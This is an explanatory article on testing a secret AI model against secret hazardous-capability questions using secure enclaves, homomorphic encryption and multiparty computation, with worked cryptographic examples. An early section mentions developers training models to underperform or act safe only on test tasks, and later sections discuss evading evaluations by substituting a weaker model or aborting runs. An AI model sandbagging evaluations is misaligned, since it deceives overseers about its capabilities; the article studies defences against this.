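# Secure enclaves, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation for testing a secret AI model on secret tests

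## The problem of two secrets and three ways to compute on them

Confidential evaluation means testing an AI model without showing the test to the model's owner or the model to the tester. For a system that reads and writes text, the model is mostly its weights, billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. The test is a set of questions with rules for grading the answers. Engineers have three main ways to compute a score while keeping both secret. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows arithmetic on encrypted data. In multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a joint result on data that none of them can read. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describe MPC as a theoretical curiosity of the 1980s that has since become a tool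 for real systems.

### Two secrets and one score

Suppose one state's national laboratory has built a powerful language model, and a rival state's institute has written questions that test for hazardous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. The two governments have agreed to a test, and both want it to reveal only the score. The laboratory is the model owner and the institute is the evaluator. The host is whoever physically controls the machine that runs the test, which may be the laboratory, the institute or an outsider such as a cloud company.

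Nuclear inspection poses a similar problem. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) examines the same technologies for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose analysts could use plant data that operators may consider too sensitive to share.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Let P_M be what the model owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Similarly, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

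A laboratory has good reason to keep its model's weights secret, because training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more and governments increasingly treat the theft of weights as a matter of national security.

The institute has its own reasons to keep its tests secret. Questions about weapons can themselves contain dangerous information. Questions also stop working as a test if they leak into training data, which can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A rival might also train on the questions deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to underperform, or to behave safely, on exactly the tasks in the test. Bucknall and his co-authors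 compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test by signs such as the position of the steering wheel.

Bucknall and colleagues concede that a model's owner may have no explicit need to see the test questions. The owner does need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds, but the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions. They also consider two arguments for open tests. The first is that outsiders can check a test's quality only if they can read it. The second is that an owner who knows the test can help improve it, as Anthropic said it could have done for an audit by the evaluation group now called METR. They answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that evaluators could get more information about the model instead of the owner's help. The second argument is much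 weaker between rivals, because the help would come from the party with the most to gain from a low score. The first seems harder to dismiss, because an owner who never sees the questions cannot tell whether the test is fair.

Ordinary access exposes either the model or the tests. The owner usually runs the model on its own computers and the evaluator sends questions through an interface (API), so the owner can read every question. Some companies promise to retain nothing, but the evaluator has no clear way to verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld the fully private set.

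The alternative is to give the institute the weights. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call the difficulty with this the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The recipient controls its copy, and usually no technical limit stops it from sharing that copy with others. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier model weights to protect a benchmark. If companies will not do this within one country, a state is unlikely to do it for a rival.

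If both sides could find a third party they trusted completely, it could take the weights from one and the questions from the other, run the test, announce the score and forget everything else. Bucknall and colleagues discuss such a neutral intermediary and expect it to be politically difficult. Bluemke and colleagues add what they call the recursive oversight problem, which is that the overseer now knows more than anyone else and must itself be overseen.

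Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with the imaginary third party. The protocol is secure if a dishonest participant can learn and do no more than it could if the third party ran the test. This standard leaves two gaps. The score itself may reveal something about the model or the tests. The laboratory could also submit a weaker model than the one it promised, since the third party tests whatever weights it receives. A secure protocol does not by itself prevent this second problem, called input substitution.

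### What a language model has to compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. A long stack of layers turns these numbers into a score for every token that might come next. One such run is called a forward pass. A single forward pass can be enough for a multiple-choice question, since the grader only has to compare the scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D". A written answer needs roughly one forward pass for each token the model writes.

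The layers perform two kinds of operation. Linear operations multiply the numbers by weights and add up the results. Nonlinear operations do what weighting and adding cannot, such as setting negative values to zero or turning a list of scores into proportions. The nonlinear steps are a small part of the arithmetic on an ordinary chip, but they cause much of the difficulty in computing under encryption.

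Running a model normally requires direct access to the inputs and the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. An enclave allows that access inside a sealed environment, whereas FHE and MPC replace the ordinary arithmetic with methods that compute on the numbers while they stay hidden.

### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. According to Trask and colleagues, this protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key to encrypt whatever the enclave stores in memory, so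 an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The data are unencrypted inside the processor, so enclaves run at close to normal speed.

Secrecy from the host is of little use if the program in the enclave is the wrong one. Attestation deals with this. For the laboratory and the institute it would go roughly as follows:

1. They agree on a program that loads a model, puts the questions to it, grades the answers and releases only the score. Both read the source code.
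2. The host starts the enclave. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes together with a public key that the enclave has just created.
3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report. Then it compares the hashes with those it gets by building the program from source itself.
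4. If everything matches, the laboratory releases the key that decrypts its weights, and the institute sends its questions encrypted to the enclave's public key.
5. The program runs, returns the score and shuts down.

Step 1 is harder when the code is secret too. The model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, is often as sensitive as the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a generic loader that anyone may inspect. The loader receives both the architecture and the weights as encrypted data. Trask and his co-authors let each party hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. They tried an enclave on one of Google's Gemini models but did not manage the full check on the code.

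Large models also need graphics processors, so the sealed space has to extend to those. Nvidia's H100 chip supports this natively. An older method attaches an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not fully secure.

The main attraction of enclaves is speed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts generative models in enclaves partly because cryptographic inference still takes a lot of computation in practice. But enclaves require users to trust that the host and the chip's manufacturer will not collude, as Trask and colleagues put it. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article that also presents the enclave company Opaque, goes further and tells users that they can assume the cloud provider is "a well-intended organization". That may be fair for a hospital renting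 machines from a large cloud company. The running case is nearly the opposite, because the host could be the rival itself and the chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all companies of one country.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the institute encrypts its questions under its own key and sends the ciphertexts to the laboratory. The laboratory computes on them with its weights and returns an encrypted output, which only the institute can decrypt. For example, if the institute encrypts 2 and 3 and the laboratory adds the ciphertexts, the result decrypts to 5, and the laboratory sees none of the three numbers.

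The weights can stay in plaintext throughout, because they never leave the laboratory's machines and FHE can multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. Martindale and colleagues also encrypt the weights in their walk-through, but this arrangement does not require it. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The model's owner encrypts part of the model and sends it to the data holder, who does the heavy computation. But the owner holds the decryption key, so here the laboratory would be decrypting values that the model had computed from the institute's questions.

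Most work on running language models on encrypted data uses CKKS, a scheme named after its four inventors. It computes on decimal numbers with small errors, while other common schemes compute on whole numbers exactly. Like them, it supports only addition and multiplication, which is enough for a model's linear layers. Engineers have to replace each nonlinear function with a polynomial, a formula built only from sums and products, that approximates it over the range of likely inputs. Inputs outside that range can produce badly wrong results.

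The other difficulty is noise. Every ciphertext contains a little randomness, which it needs to be secure, and each operation adds more, especially multiplication. After too many operations, the ciphertext no longer decrypts to the right answer. For a shallow network, one can choose settings in advance that keep the noise within bounds. A deep network needs bootstrapping, which reduces the noise in a ciphertext so that the computation can continue. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, but Craig Gentry used it to build the first scheme with no limit on the number of operations. Encryption also makes the data much larger. In one example from Martindale and colleagues, a megabyte becomes 16 gigabytes.

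Decrypting partway through would avoid all this, but it can expose the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) does not claim to keep the model secret, because observations within the network divide it into shallow segments, each of which can then be recovered by regression that takes little compute. Its encryption also begins only after the token lookup. This matters here because the institute would need the laboratory's lookup table, which is part of the model, to do that step itself, while the laboratory would see the questions if it did the lookup unencrypted.

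The institute decrypts the model's raw output and computes the score itself, so it learns more than the ideal third party would tell it. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers have used output probabilities to infer hidden details of a model's dimensions. The laboratory has to trust the score the institute reports, unless the two sides also grade under encryption and decrypt the result jointly.

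### Multiparty computation

MPC usually starts from secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose one of the laboratory's weights is 17 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. The laboratory picks a random number, say 60, as the first share. The second share is then 57, because 60 + 57 = 117, which leaves 17. The laboratory keeps the 60 and gives the 57 to the institute. The institute learns nothing about the weight from its share, because every possible weight from 0 to 99 has a first share that would fit.

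Now let the institute share a secret of its own, 25, as 90 and 35. To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds:

| | First share | Second share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 | 57 | 17 |
| Institute's number | 90 | 35 | 25 |
| Result | 50 | 92 | 42 |

Neither party has seen the other's number, and 42 is the right answer.

Multiplying two secrets takes more work, and a forward pass consists largely of multiplying secret inputs by secret weights. Martindale and colleagues describe one standard method, in which the parties prepare shares of three random numbers a, b and c beforehand, where c = a × b. To multiply a weight w by an input x, they reveal d = w − a and e = x − b, which reveal nothing about w and x as long as a and b stay hidden. The product is then c + d·b + e·a + d·e, and each party can compute its share of the product on its own. For example,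 working modulo 100 with w = 17, x = 3, a = 40, b = 8 and c = 20, the differences d and e are 77 and 95. The four terms are 20, 16, 0 and 15, which add up to 51, or 17 × 3. The method is exact, but the parties have to exchange messages and use fresh random numbers for every multiplication.

Nonlinear steps need further exchanges or a different technique, such as the garbled circuit, which goes back to Andrew Yao. One party writes the computation as a network of simple logic gates and encrypts the table of results for each gate. The other party works through the gates without learning what the intermediate values mean. Many systems switch between the two techniques. Both parties must also know the function they are computing, so a standard protocol hides the weights but generally not the architecture.

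The parties can run the protocol between themselves or send shares to outside servers that run it for them. Using servers is faster but requires assuming that they won't collude, because if enough of them pool their shares, they can rebuild both the weights and the questions. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* treats protocols in which each party need trust only itself as the natural standard, and notes that people give this up for speed. Protecting against a party that departs from the protocol adds further overhead, and De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) cite high overhead, especially in that setting, as a reason few organisations use MPC.

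### Where the trust goes

| Arrangement | Who holds what | Whom or what the parties must trust | What fails if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's API | The owner has the weights and sees the questions | The owner's promise not to keep or use the questions | The questions leak, and later scores mean little |
| Handing over the weights | The evaluator has both | The evaluator's promise not to copy the weights | The owner loses the model for good |
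| Third party | The third party has both | The third party's honesty and security | Both secrets leak, or the score is false |
| Enclave | The host has the machine; both secrets are in the clear inside the chip | The chip's design and manufacturer, the host's inability to break in, the attested program | Whoever breaks in can read both secrets; with the signing key they can also fake the attestation |
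| FHE | The owner has the weights and encrypted questions; the evaluator has the key | The encryption, the owner to run the agreed computation, the evaluator to report honestly | The score is false; if the encryption itself fails, the questions leak |
| MPC | Each party or server has shares | The protocol's assumptions about cheating; with outside servers, non-collusion | Colluding servers read both secrets; a cheat may falsify the score or learn more |

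The options in this table pose different risks to the two sides. If the enclave is on the laboratory's premises, the institute has to worry that the laboratory might extract its questions, while the laboratory worries mainly about what the program might leak. If the enclave is at the institute, the laboratory has more to fear, because its weights are then held by the party that wants them. With FHE, the weights stay at the laboratory, which should suit it, and even a cheating laboratory cannot read the questions. But it can run a different computation on them, and plain FHE gives the institute no evidence of this.

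## What security proofs promise when a party cheats

The laboratory could cheat by running the wrong computation on encrypted questions. In a multiparty protocol, it could also send altered messages, stop halfway, or follow every rule and study what it receives. The definition of security used in a proof determines which kinds of cheating the proof covers.

### Comparing a protocol with an ideal third party

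The standard definition makes the comparison with an imaginary third party exact. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe an ideal run that goes as follows when one party is dishonest:

1. Each party sends an input to the third party. The honest party sends its real input. The dishonest one may send any other input of the same length, or refuse.
2. The third party computes the agreed function and gives the dishonest party its result.
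3. The dishonest party tells the third party to continue or to stop. The honest party gets its result only if the answer is "continue".

In the real run there is no third party, and an attacker A controls the dishonest party and can send any messages it likes. The protocol is secure if, for every such A, there is an attacker S in the ideal run that achieves the same effect:

IDEAL(S) ≈ REAL(A)

Each side of this formula represents what the attacker ends up with, together with the honest party's output. ≈ means that no program with a feasible running time can tell the two sides apart, except with negligible probability. S, called a simulator, receives only its own input and result. If it can reproduce everything A saw, then A learned nothing from the protocol beyond that input and result.

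In the earlier example, the institute received 57 as its share of the weight 17. A simulator that knows nothing about the weight can pick a random number from 0 to 99, which has exactly the same distribution as a real share. In the same way, it can simulate the differences d and e that the parties reveal to multiply, because the hidden numbers a and b make those differences uniformly random.

The definition covers more than secrecy. The comparison includes the honest party's output, so a dishonest party cannot corrupt the result unnoticed. The dishonest party must also choose its input without knowing the other party's, so the laboratory cannot look at the questions and then pick a model to suit them.

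These guarantees have limits. Aumann and Lindell assume that the set of dishonest parties is fixed before the protocol starts, so their proof does not cover a state that breaks into an honest party's server halfway through. They also prove that larger protocols can be built from secure smaller ones, but only if no other protocol runs at the same time as one of the smaller ones. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* notes that MPC does not protect an honest party against side-channel attacks, which read secrets from the physical or timing traces its machine leaves.

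### Opponents who follow the rules

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but analyses the messages it receives to learn more than it should. Aumann and Lindell consider protection against such parties suitable only where the participants essentially trust each other and worry mainly about accidental leaks. In the running case, such protection would cover a laboratory that runs the agreed software while an intelligence service reads the logs, but not an intelligence service that changes the software.

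A party that cheats can sometimes change the score easily. Suppose the model has answered 71 questions correctly, and the parties hold this number as two shares that add up to 71 modulo 100. The laboratory holds 84 and the institute holds 87. To reveal the score, they show each other their shares. If the laboratory shows 64 instead of 84, the score comes out as 51. The laboratory does not need to know the true score to lower it by 20, and the institute sees nothing wrong. The institute can cheat too, and can sometimes extract the model's weights by departing from a semi-honest protocol.

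Many fast systems nevertheless offer only semi-honest security. Function secret sharing, for example, splits functions as well as numbers into shares, and Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* that most systems running it on graphics processors are only semi-honest secure. They add that the operating system, drivers and network software control the data's whole path and are the easiest parts to subvert. A rival state controls all of these on its own machines, so semi-honest security seems inadequate for the running case.

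### Cheating at the risk of detection

Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle course that allows some cheating to succeed but makes detection likely. They call a party covert if it is willing to cheat but does not want the others to find out. They had in mind companies and also political and diplomatic settings, where exposure is embarrassing and damages a reputation.

The deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures how likely cheating is to be detected. If an attacker's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. The required detection probability scales with p because nobody can catch a party more often than it cheats.

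With ε = 0.5, a single cheat escapes detection half the time, but twenty cheats in separate runs all escape with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. This would strongly deter some kinds of cheating. For example, if each question is a separate run and the laboratory wants to turn twenty right answers into wrong ones, it has to cheat twenty times, and the institute is almost certain to detect at least one of them.

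Stealing the weights is different, because the institute may need to succeed only once. Under the definition, an undetected cheat can give the attacker all the honest party's inputs, which here means the whole model. A particular protocol might leak less, but the proof would not guarantee it.

What a cheater keeps after being detected also matters. Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition. In the weakest, an attacker may be able to cheat selectively, when the other party's secret is worth the risk. In the middle version, the attacker must decide whether to cheat before it learns anything, but a cheater receives the other party's inputs even when detected. In the strongest, a detected cheater learns nothing. The middle version would be useless against a state willing to be exposed, since the state's first attempt could give it the weights whether or not it was caught.

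Even in the strongest version, ε has to be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, calculate how high. Let U_h be the value to a party of an honest run, U_c the value of a successful cheat and U_f the value of a cheat that fails. A cheater can expect ε × U_f + (1 − ε) × U_c, so honesty pays better if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

If an honest run has a value of 0, exposure causes a loss of 1, and stealing the weights brings a gain of G, the condition becomes ε > G / (G + 1). So ε must be above 0.5 if the gain equals the loss from exposure, and above 0.99 if the gain is 99 times that loss.

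Both values are hard to estimate, but a leading model is worth a great deal to a rival, and states have often accepted the embarrassment of being caught spying. The laboratory also cannot take back stolen weights. A deterrence factor of 0.5 is therefore probably far too low to protect the weights, although it may be enough to protect individual answers.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Public exposure would harm a cheater more than detection by the other party alone. In the basic covert model, however, the institute might know that the laboratory had cheated but be unable to convince anyone else, because the institute could have made up the record of the exchange. Each government could then accuse the other, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

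Asharov and Orlandi designed a protocol in which an honest party that detects cheating gets a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate does not reveal the honest party's input, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame an honest party.

Having both parties sign all their messages is not enough for this. When one party asks the other to open part of its work for inspection, a cheater can stop replying, which leaves suspicion but no proof. Publishing the signed messages might also expose the honest party's secret. Asharov and Orlandi use a signed form of oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a sender offers several messages and the receiver gets one without the sender learning which. The party under inspection has to supply signed answers to every possible challenge in advance, and the inspector then collects the answer to one. A cheater therefore has to risk being caught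 before it knows what the inspector will check. This protocol is only slightly less efficient than the original covert one.

A lower ε satisfies the inequality when the loss from public exposure replaces the smaller loss from private exposure. In the example where the weights are worth 99 times the loss from exposure to the rival alone, suppose that public exposure causes ten times that loss. The required ε then falls from 0.99 to about 0.91.

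A certificate of cheating seems well suited to rival states, since allies and neutral governments could check it. But the certificate only ties the cheating to a signing key, and a government could claim that someone had stolen the key. A state that wants the weights badly enough may also accept being publicly exposed.

### Catching every departure from the protocol

A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, whatever the consequences. If a protocol is secure against malicious parties, any attempt to cheat fails except with a tiny probability, so its security does not depend on deterrence.

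One way to achieve this is to authenticate the shares. The SPDZ family of protocols attaches a tag to every shared number. The parties hold shares of a key k that neither of them knows. The tag on a number x is k × x, which the parties also hold as shares.

If the score is again 71 and k is 23, the tag is 23 × 71, which equals 17 when we now work modulo 101. If the laboratory lowers the score to 51 by changing its share, the correct tag becomes 62. The laboratory would have to add 45 to its share of the tag to match. It cannot calculate this number without knowing k, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly.

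The parties can check the tag without revealing the key. Each multiplies its share of k by the announced score and subtracts its share of the tag. Each then commits to the result before seeing the other's, so neither can adjust its answer. The answers should add up to 0, but here they add up to 45, so the institute rejects the score.

The tags remain valid as the computation proceeds. To add two numbers, the parties also add their tags. To multiply, they use prepared random numbers as before, but these now have tags too.

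The example uses 101 because it is prime. Modulo 100, the laboratory could change the score by 50. The tag would then have to change by 0 if k is even and by 50 if k is odd, so the laboratory could guess the right change half the time. Computers naturally calculate modulo 2⁶⁴, which has the same weakness, and Xue and colleagues show that their security bound does not hold with that modulus. They use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead and put three independent tags on each number. With up to 2³² batches of checks, they bound the chance that a false value gets through at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

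In the design of Xue and colleagues, a protected hardware module in each server prepares the tagged random numbers, so the proof holds only if the modules are sound. The parties can instead prepare the numbers themselves with further cryptography, but this has more overhead. Even with the modules, the design has 2.5 to 3.5 times the delay of its semi-honest predecessor in Xue and colleagues' performance model.

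Garbled circuits need a different check because the party that runs one cannot see what it computes. The party that made it could therefore send a circuit that always gives a low score. The usual remedy is cut-and-choose. The maker sends several garbled copies of the circuit, and the other party picks all but one at random for the maker to open. If those are correct, the other party runs the remaining copy. The first version of Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) uses two copies for a deterrence factor of 1/2 and ten copies for 9/10.

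A cheating maker has another option. It also supplies the codes with which the other party enters its secret, one code for each possible value of each bit. For one bit of a question, the laboratory could supply a working code for 0 and a broken one for 1. If the run fails, it knows that the bit was 1. To prevent this, Aumann and Lindell split each bit into m random pieces, so that the failure of any one piece says nothing about the bit. With ℓ copies of the circuit, the deterrence factor is

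ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three copies and three pieces give exactly 0.5, and ten of each give about 0.9.

Adding copies keeps raising the deterrence factor, but slowly. If the weights are worth 99 times the loss from being caught cheating, the laboratory needs more than 100 copies of a circuit that is already enormous for a language model. Full malicious security requires a much smaller chance of error than cut-and-choose with one remaining copy can achieve. In 2010, Aumann and Lindell compared their protocol with a maliciously secure one whose communication grew in proportion to a security parameter of at least 680, although later researchers might have been able to reduce that parameter to 160.

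### A third server between two rivals

Protocols that assume most participants are honest are faster. With three servers, at most one may cheat. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* stresses that the servers must also be in separate trust domains, meaning that different organisations control them.

The laboratory and the institute can each run one server, but the third has to belong to someone else. A neutral state is an obvious candidate. It would have an easier task than a trusted intermediary who receives the weights and the questions in readable form, because it could learn nothing about either from its own shares.

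Both rivals would still have to believe that the neutral state is not secretly helping the other. The protocol cannot detect the neutral state passing its shares to the institute, because the two can combine their shares outside the protocol. They could do so years later if the third server had kept a copy of its shares. Breaking into that server would have the same effect as bribing its operator, and states are good at breaking into servers. The non-collusion assumption is therefore a judgement about alliances and computer security, which no proof can support.

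*MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, points out that classical security definitions limit only what the attacker learns. If one honest party learns another honest party's input, this does not count as a breach of privacy. A protocol could therefore reveal the laboratory's weights to an honest third server and still be secure under the definition. The laboratory would need a stronger guarantee that also limits what honest parties learn.

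Rivals have one advantage over ordinary users of MPC: they are very unlikely to collude with each other. They could drop the third server and run a protocol between the two of them, in which each side needs to trust only itself. But without an honest majority, the protocol is slower and cannot guarantee fairness in general.

### Stopping once the score is out

A protocol is fair if a dishonest party gets its result only when the honest party gets one too. The ideal run above is not fair, because the dishonest party sees its result and can then tell the third party to stop before the honest party gets one. Cryptographers call this weaker guarantee security with abort.

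They settle for it because Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if one of them may stop early. Before the first message, neither party can predict the outcome, and after the last message both know it. Since they take turns, at some point one of them must know noticeably more than the other, and it can stop there if it dislikes the likely outcome. In a protocol with r rounds, one party can always bias the outcome by an amount on the order of 1/r. Cryptographers later found fair two-party protocols for some functions, but Cleve's result rules out a method that works for every function.

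The laboratory could stop early to hide a bad result. If it learns the score first and the score shows a dangerous capability, it can blame a network fault, retrain the model and ask for another test. If the institute learns the score first, it can withhold the score from the laboratory.

The parties can at least choose who learns the score first. Aumann and Lindell describe a construction that would let the institute receive the score and pass it on without being able to change it. The laboratory includes three random numbers r, a and b in its input. Along with the score, the institute receives u = r + score and v = a × u + b, calculated in a large finite field. It sends u and v to the laboratory, which checks that v = a × u + b and subtracts r from u to get the score. The institute can withhold u and v, but if it alters them, the laboratory will almost certainly notice.

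This order seems better for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the laboratory has the stronger motive to suppress the score. It can still interrupt the run, but only before it knows the result. The two governments could agree to treat an interrupted run as a failed test.

A real fault would then look like cheating. Aumann and Lindell accept this in their main definitions because, they argue, each party can save its messages to disk and resume after a crash, so a crash that destroys everything at a critical moment would be highly suspicious. They also offer a variant that never treats an honest halt as cheating. This variant may be safer between rivals, because the institute could itself cause a fault by cutting the connection.

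A third server could restore fairness, since two honest servers can finish the computation if the other stops, but the rivals would then have to assume that the servers do not collude. Trusted hardware does not automatically guarantee fairness either. Xue and colleagues prove only security with abort for their design.

### Submitting a different model

Under the definition, input substitution is not cheating. A laboratory that submits a weaker model can follow the rest of the protocol perfectly, so neither a deterrence factor of 1 nor full malicious security would help. Xue and colleagues list input substitution among the things their ideal third party permits or does not prevent.

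The institute can misuse its input in the same way. It could replace its questions about pathogens with questions that probe how the laboratory built the model. If the only output is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, each run reveals at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. That is tiny compared with the information in billions of weights, but leaks add up over repeated runs, so the laboratory should insist on a limit to the number of runs.

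A commitment can fix which model the parties are testing. Before the test, the laboratory combines its weights with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the result. The laboratory cannot feasibly find different weights that give the same hash, and the random number stops others from checking guesses about the weights. The protocol then checks that the weights the laboratory enters match the hash.

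This check takes a lot of computation in MPC, because the parties have to hash billions of numbers that they hold only as shares. Authenticated shares are a more limited solution that takes less computation. Once the laboratory has shared its weights, the tags prevent it from changing them, so the parties can run several tests on the same shares and know that the model has stayed the same.

Neither method shows that the laboratory deploys the model it committed to. The laboratory could commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one for its own government, or it could test the real model honestly and train it further the next day. Even a little more training changes the hash, so the institute could not tell from a mismatch whether the change was dangerous.

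Committing to the model takes much less computation with an enclave, because the program inside can hash the weights at close to normal speed and include the hash in its signed report. But the report covers only that enclave. If the laboratory also ran its public service in enclaves, users could compare the hashes and confirm that they were getting the tested model. The laboratory could still run a different model on machines that nobody has asked to inspect.

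## Shared keys and joint release of encrypted results

With plain FHE, the institute holds the key and can decrypt any ciphertext made under it, not only the score. The raw output can reveal more than the model's dimensions. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) consider a final layer that computes scores as weighted sums of d numbers. Someone who can choose those numbers and read the scores can recover the layer from d + 1 answers, which would be 769 for the models used in the paper. They add that researchers have extracted the final layer of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface for a few tens of dollars.

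The danger is greater if the laboratory also encrypts its weights, which it would have to do if an outside company ran the test. Ordinary FHE can only combine ciphertexts made under the same key. Asharov, Jain and Wichs (2011) point out in *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* that if one party chooses this key for everyone, an attacker who corrupts that party can read everyone's data. The laboratory and the institute therefore need a key that neither of them holds.

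### Splitting one key

Threshold FHE gives each party a piece of the secret key, and decryption works only if an agreed number of key holders take part. The version that Asharov, Jain and colleagues (2012) published under the same title works roughly as follows for two parties:

1. Starting from the same public random numbers, each party picks its own secret key and publishes a matching public key. The sum of the two public keys is the joint public key. The secret key that fits it is the sum of the two secret keys, which neither party ever computes.
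2. The parties exchange further masked information about their secret keys to build an evaluation key, which anyone needs in order to multiply ciphertexts.
3. Each party encrypts its input under the joint public key. One of them, or an outside host, runs the model and the grading on the ciphertexts and ends up with an encrypted score.
4. Each party applies its own piece of the key to the encrypted score. The result is called a partial decryption.
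5. Someone combines the partial decryptions and rounds off the noise to get the score.

For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 1,000 and the joint key is 7, of which the laboratory holds 3 and the institute 4. The score, 5, is multiplied by 100 to leave room for noise. The ciphertext is a pair of numbers. The first, a = 123, is random. The second is b = 123 × 7 + 500 + 2 = 1,363, or 363 modulo 1,000, where 2 is the noise. Anyone can make such a pair from the public key without knowing the joint key.

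To decrypt, the laboratory computes 123 × 3 = 369 and the institute computes 123 × 4 = 492. Subtracting both from 363 leaves −498, which is 502 modulo 1,000. The nearest multiple of 100 is 500, so the score is 5.

Computing on ciphertexts works as it does with a single key. The pair (200, 699) encrypts 3 with noise of −1. Adding it to (123, 363) part by part gives (323, 62), which decrypts to 801, or 8 after rounding. Splitting the key changes only key generation and decryption, so it adds little direct work to the long encrypted computation between them. In the system of Kanpak and colleagues, each participant sends 344 MiB once, at setup, mostly for the evaluation key.

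Threshold FHE is a form of MPC, but the parties don't exchange messages at every multiplication. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) reports that eight parties multiplied encrypted vectors 8.6 times faster than with existing methods, and with 39.3 times less communication. This computation was very small compared with running a language model, and the protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties.

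A malicious party can attack the key generation. Suppose the laboratory publishes its public key p₁ first. The institute can then publish p − p₁, where p is a public key whose secret key only the institute knows. The joint key is the sum of the two, which is p, so the institute alone can read everything the laboratory encrypts with it. According to Kanpak and colleagues, the honest side finds out only when the partial decryptions fail to combine, by which time the other side may have read its data. Requiring both parties to commit to their public keys before revealing them prevents this attack but takes one more round of messages. To protect the other steps against malicious parties, Asharov and colleagues require each party to give zero-knowledge proofs, which show that it followed the protocol and reveal nothing else.

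### Joining separate keys later

With multi-key FHE, each party generates its own key independently and encrypts its data whenever it likes. A host can combine the ciphertexts afterwards. López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan built such a scheme from NTRU, a 1990s encryption system, in *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2014).

In NTRU, decryption starts by multiplying the ciphertext by the secret key. If c₁ encrypts m₁ under the key f₁ and c₂ encrypts m₂ under f₂, then the product f₁f₂ decrypts c₁ + c₂ to m₁ + m₂ and c₁c₂ to m₁m₂. However, if the host multiplies several ciphertexts made under f₁, decryption requires a higher power of f₁, so the parties would need a different key for every computation. López-Alt and colleagues use a step called relinearisation to bring the power back to one.

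The noise also grows faster than with one key, because decryption multiplies the noise in c₁ by f₂ as well as f₁. Other multi-key schemes "expand" a ciphertext made under one key into a ciphertext under a set of keys, as Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) describe in *Threshold Multi-Key FHE and Applications to Round-Optimal MPC*. With this approach, ciphertexts usually get larger and multiplication gets slower as the number of keys rises.

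| | Threshold FHE | Multi-key FHE |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The parties generate a joint key before anyone encrypts | Each party makes its own key alone |
| Cost of computing | Similar to FHE with one key | Higher, and rises with the number of keys |
| Who decrypts | An agreed number of key holders | Everyone whose data went into the result |
| A new party joins | The parties have to change the key arrangement | The new party uses its own key, up to a limit set in advance |

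Threshold FHE seems the better choice for one laboratory and one institute that have already agreed on a test. Multi-key FHE would be more useful if institutes from several countries wanted to test the same model, because the laboratory could encrypt its weights once and each institute could use its own key.

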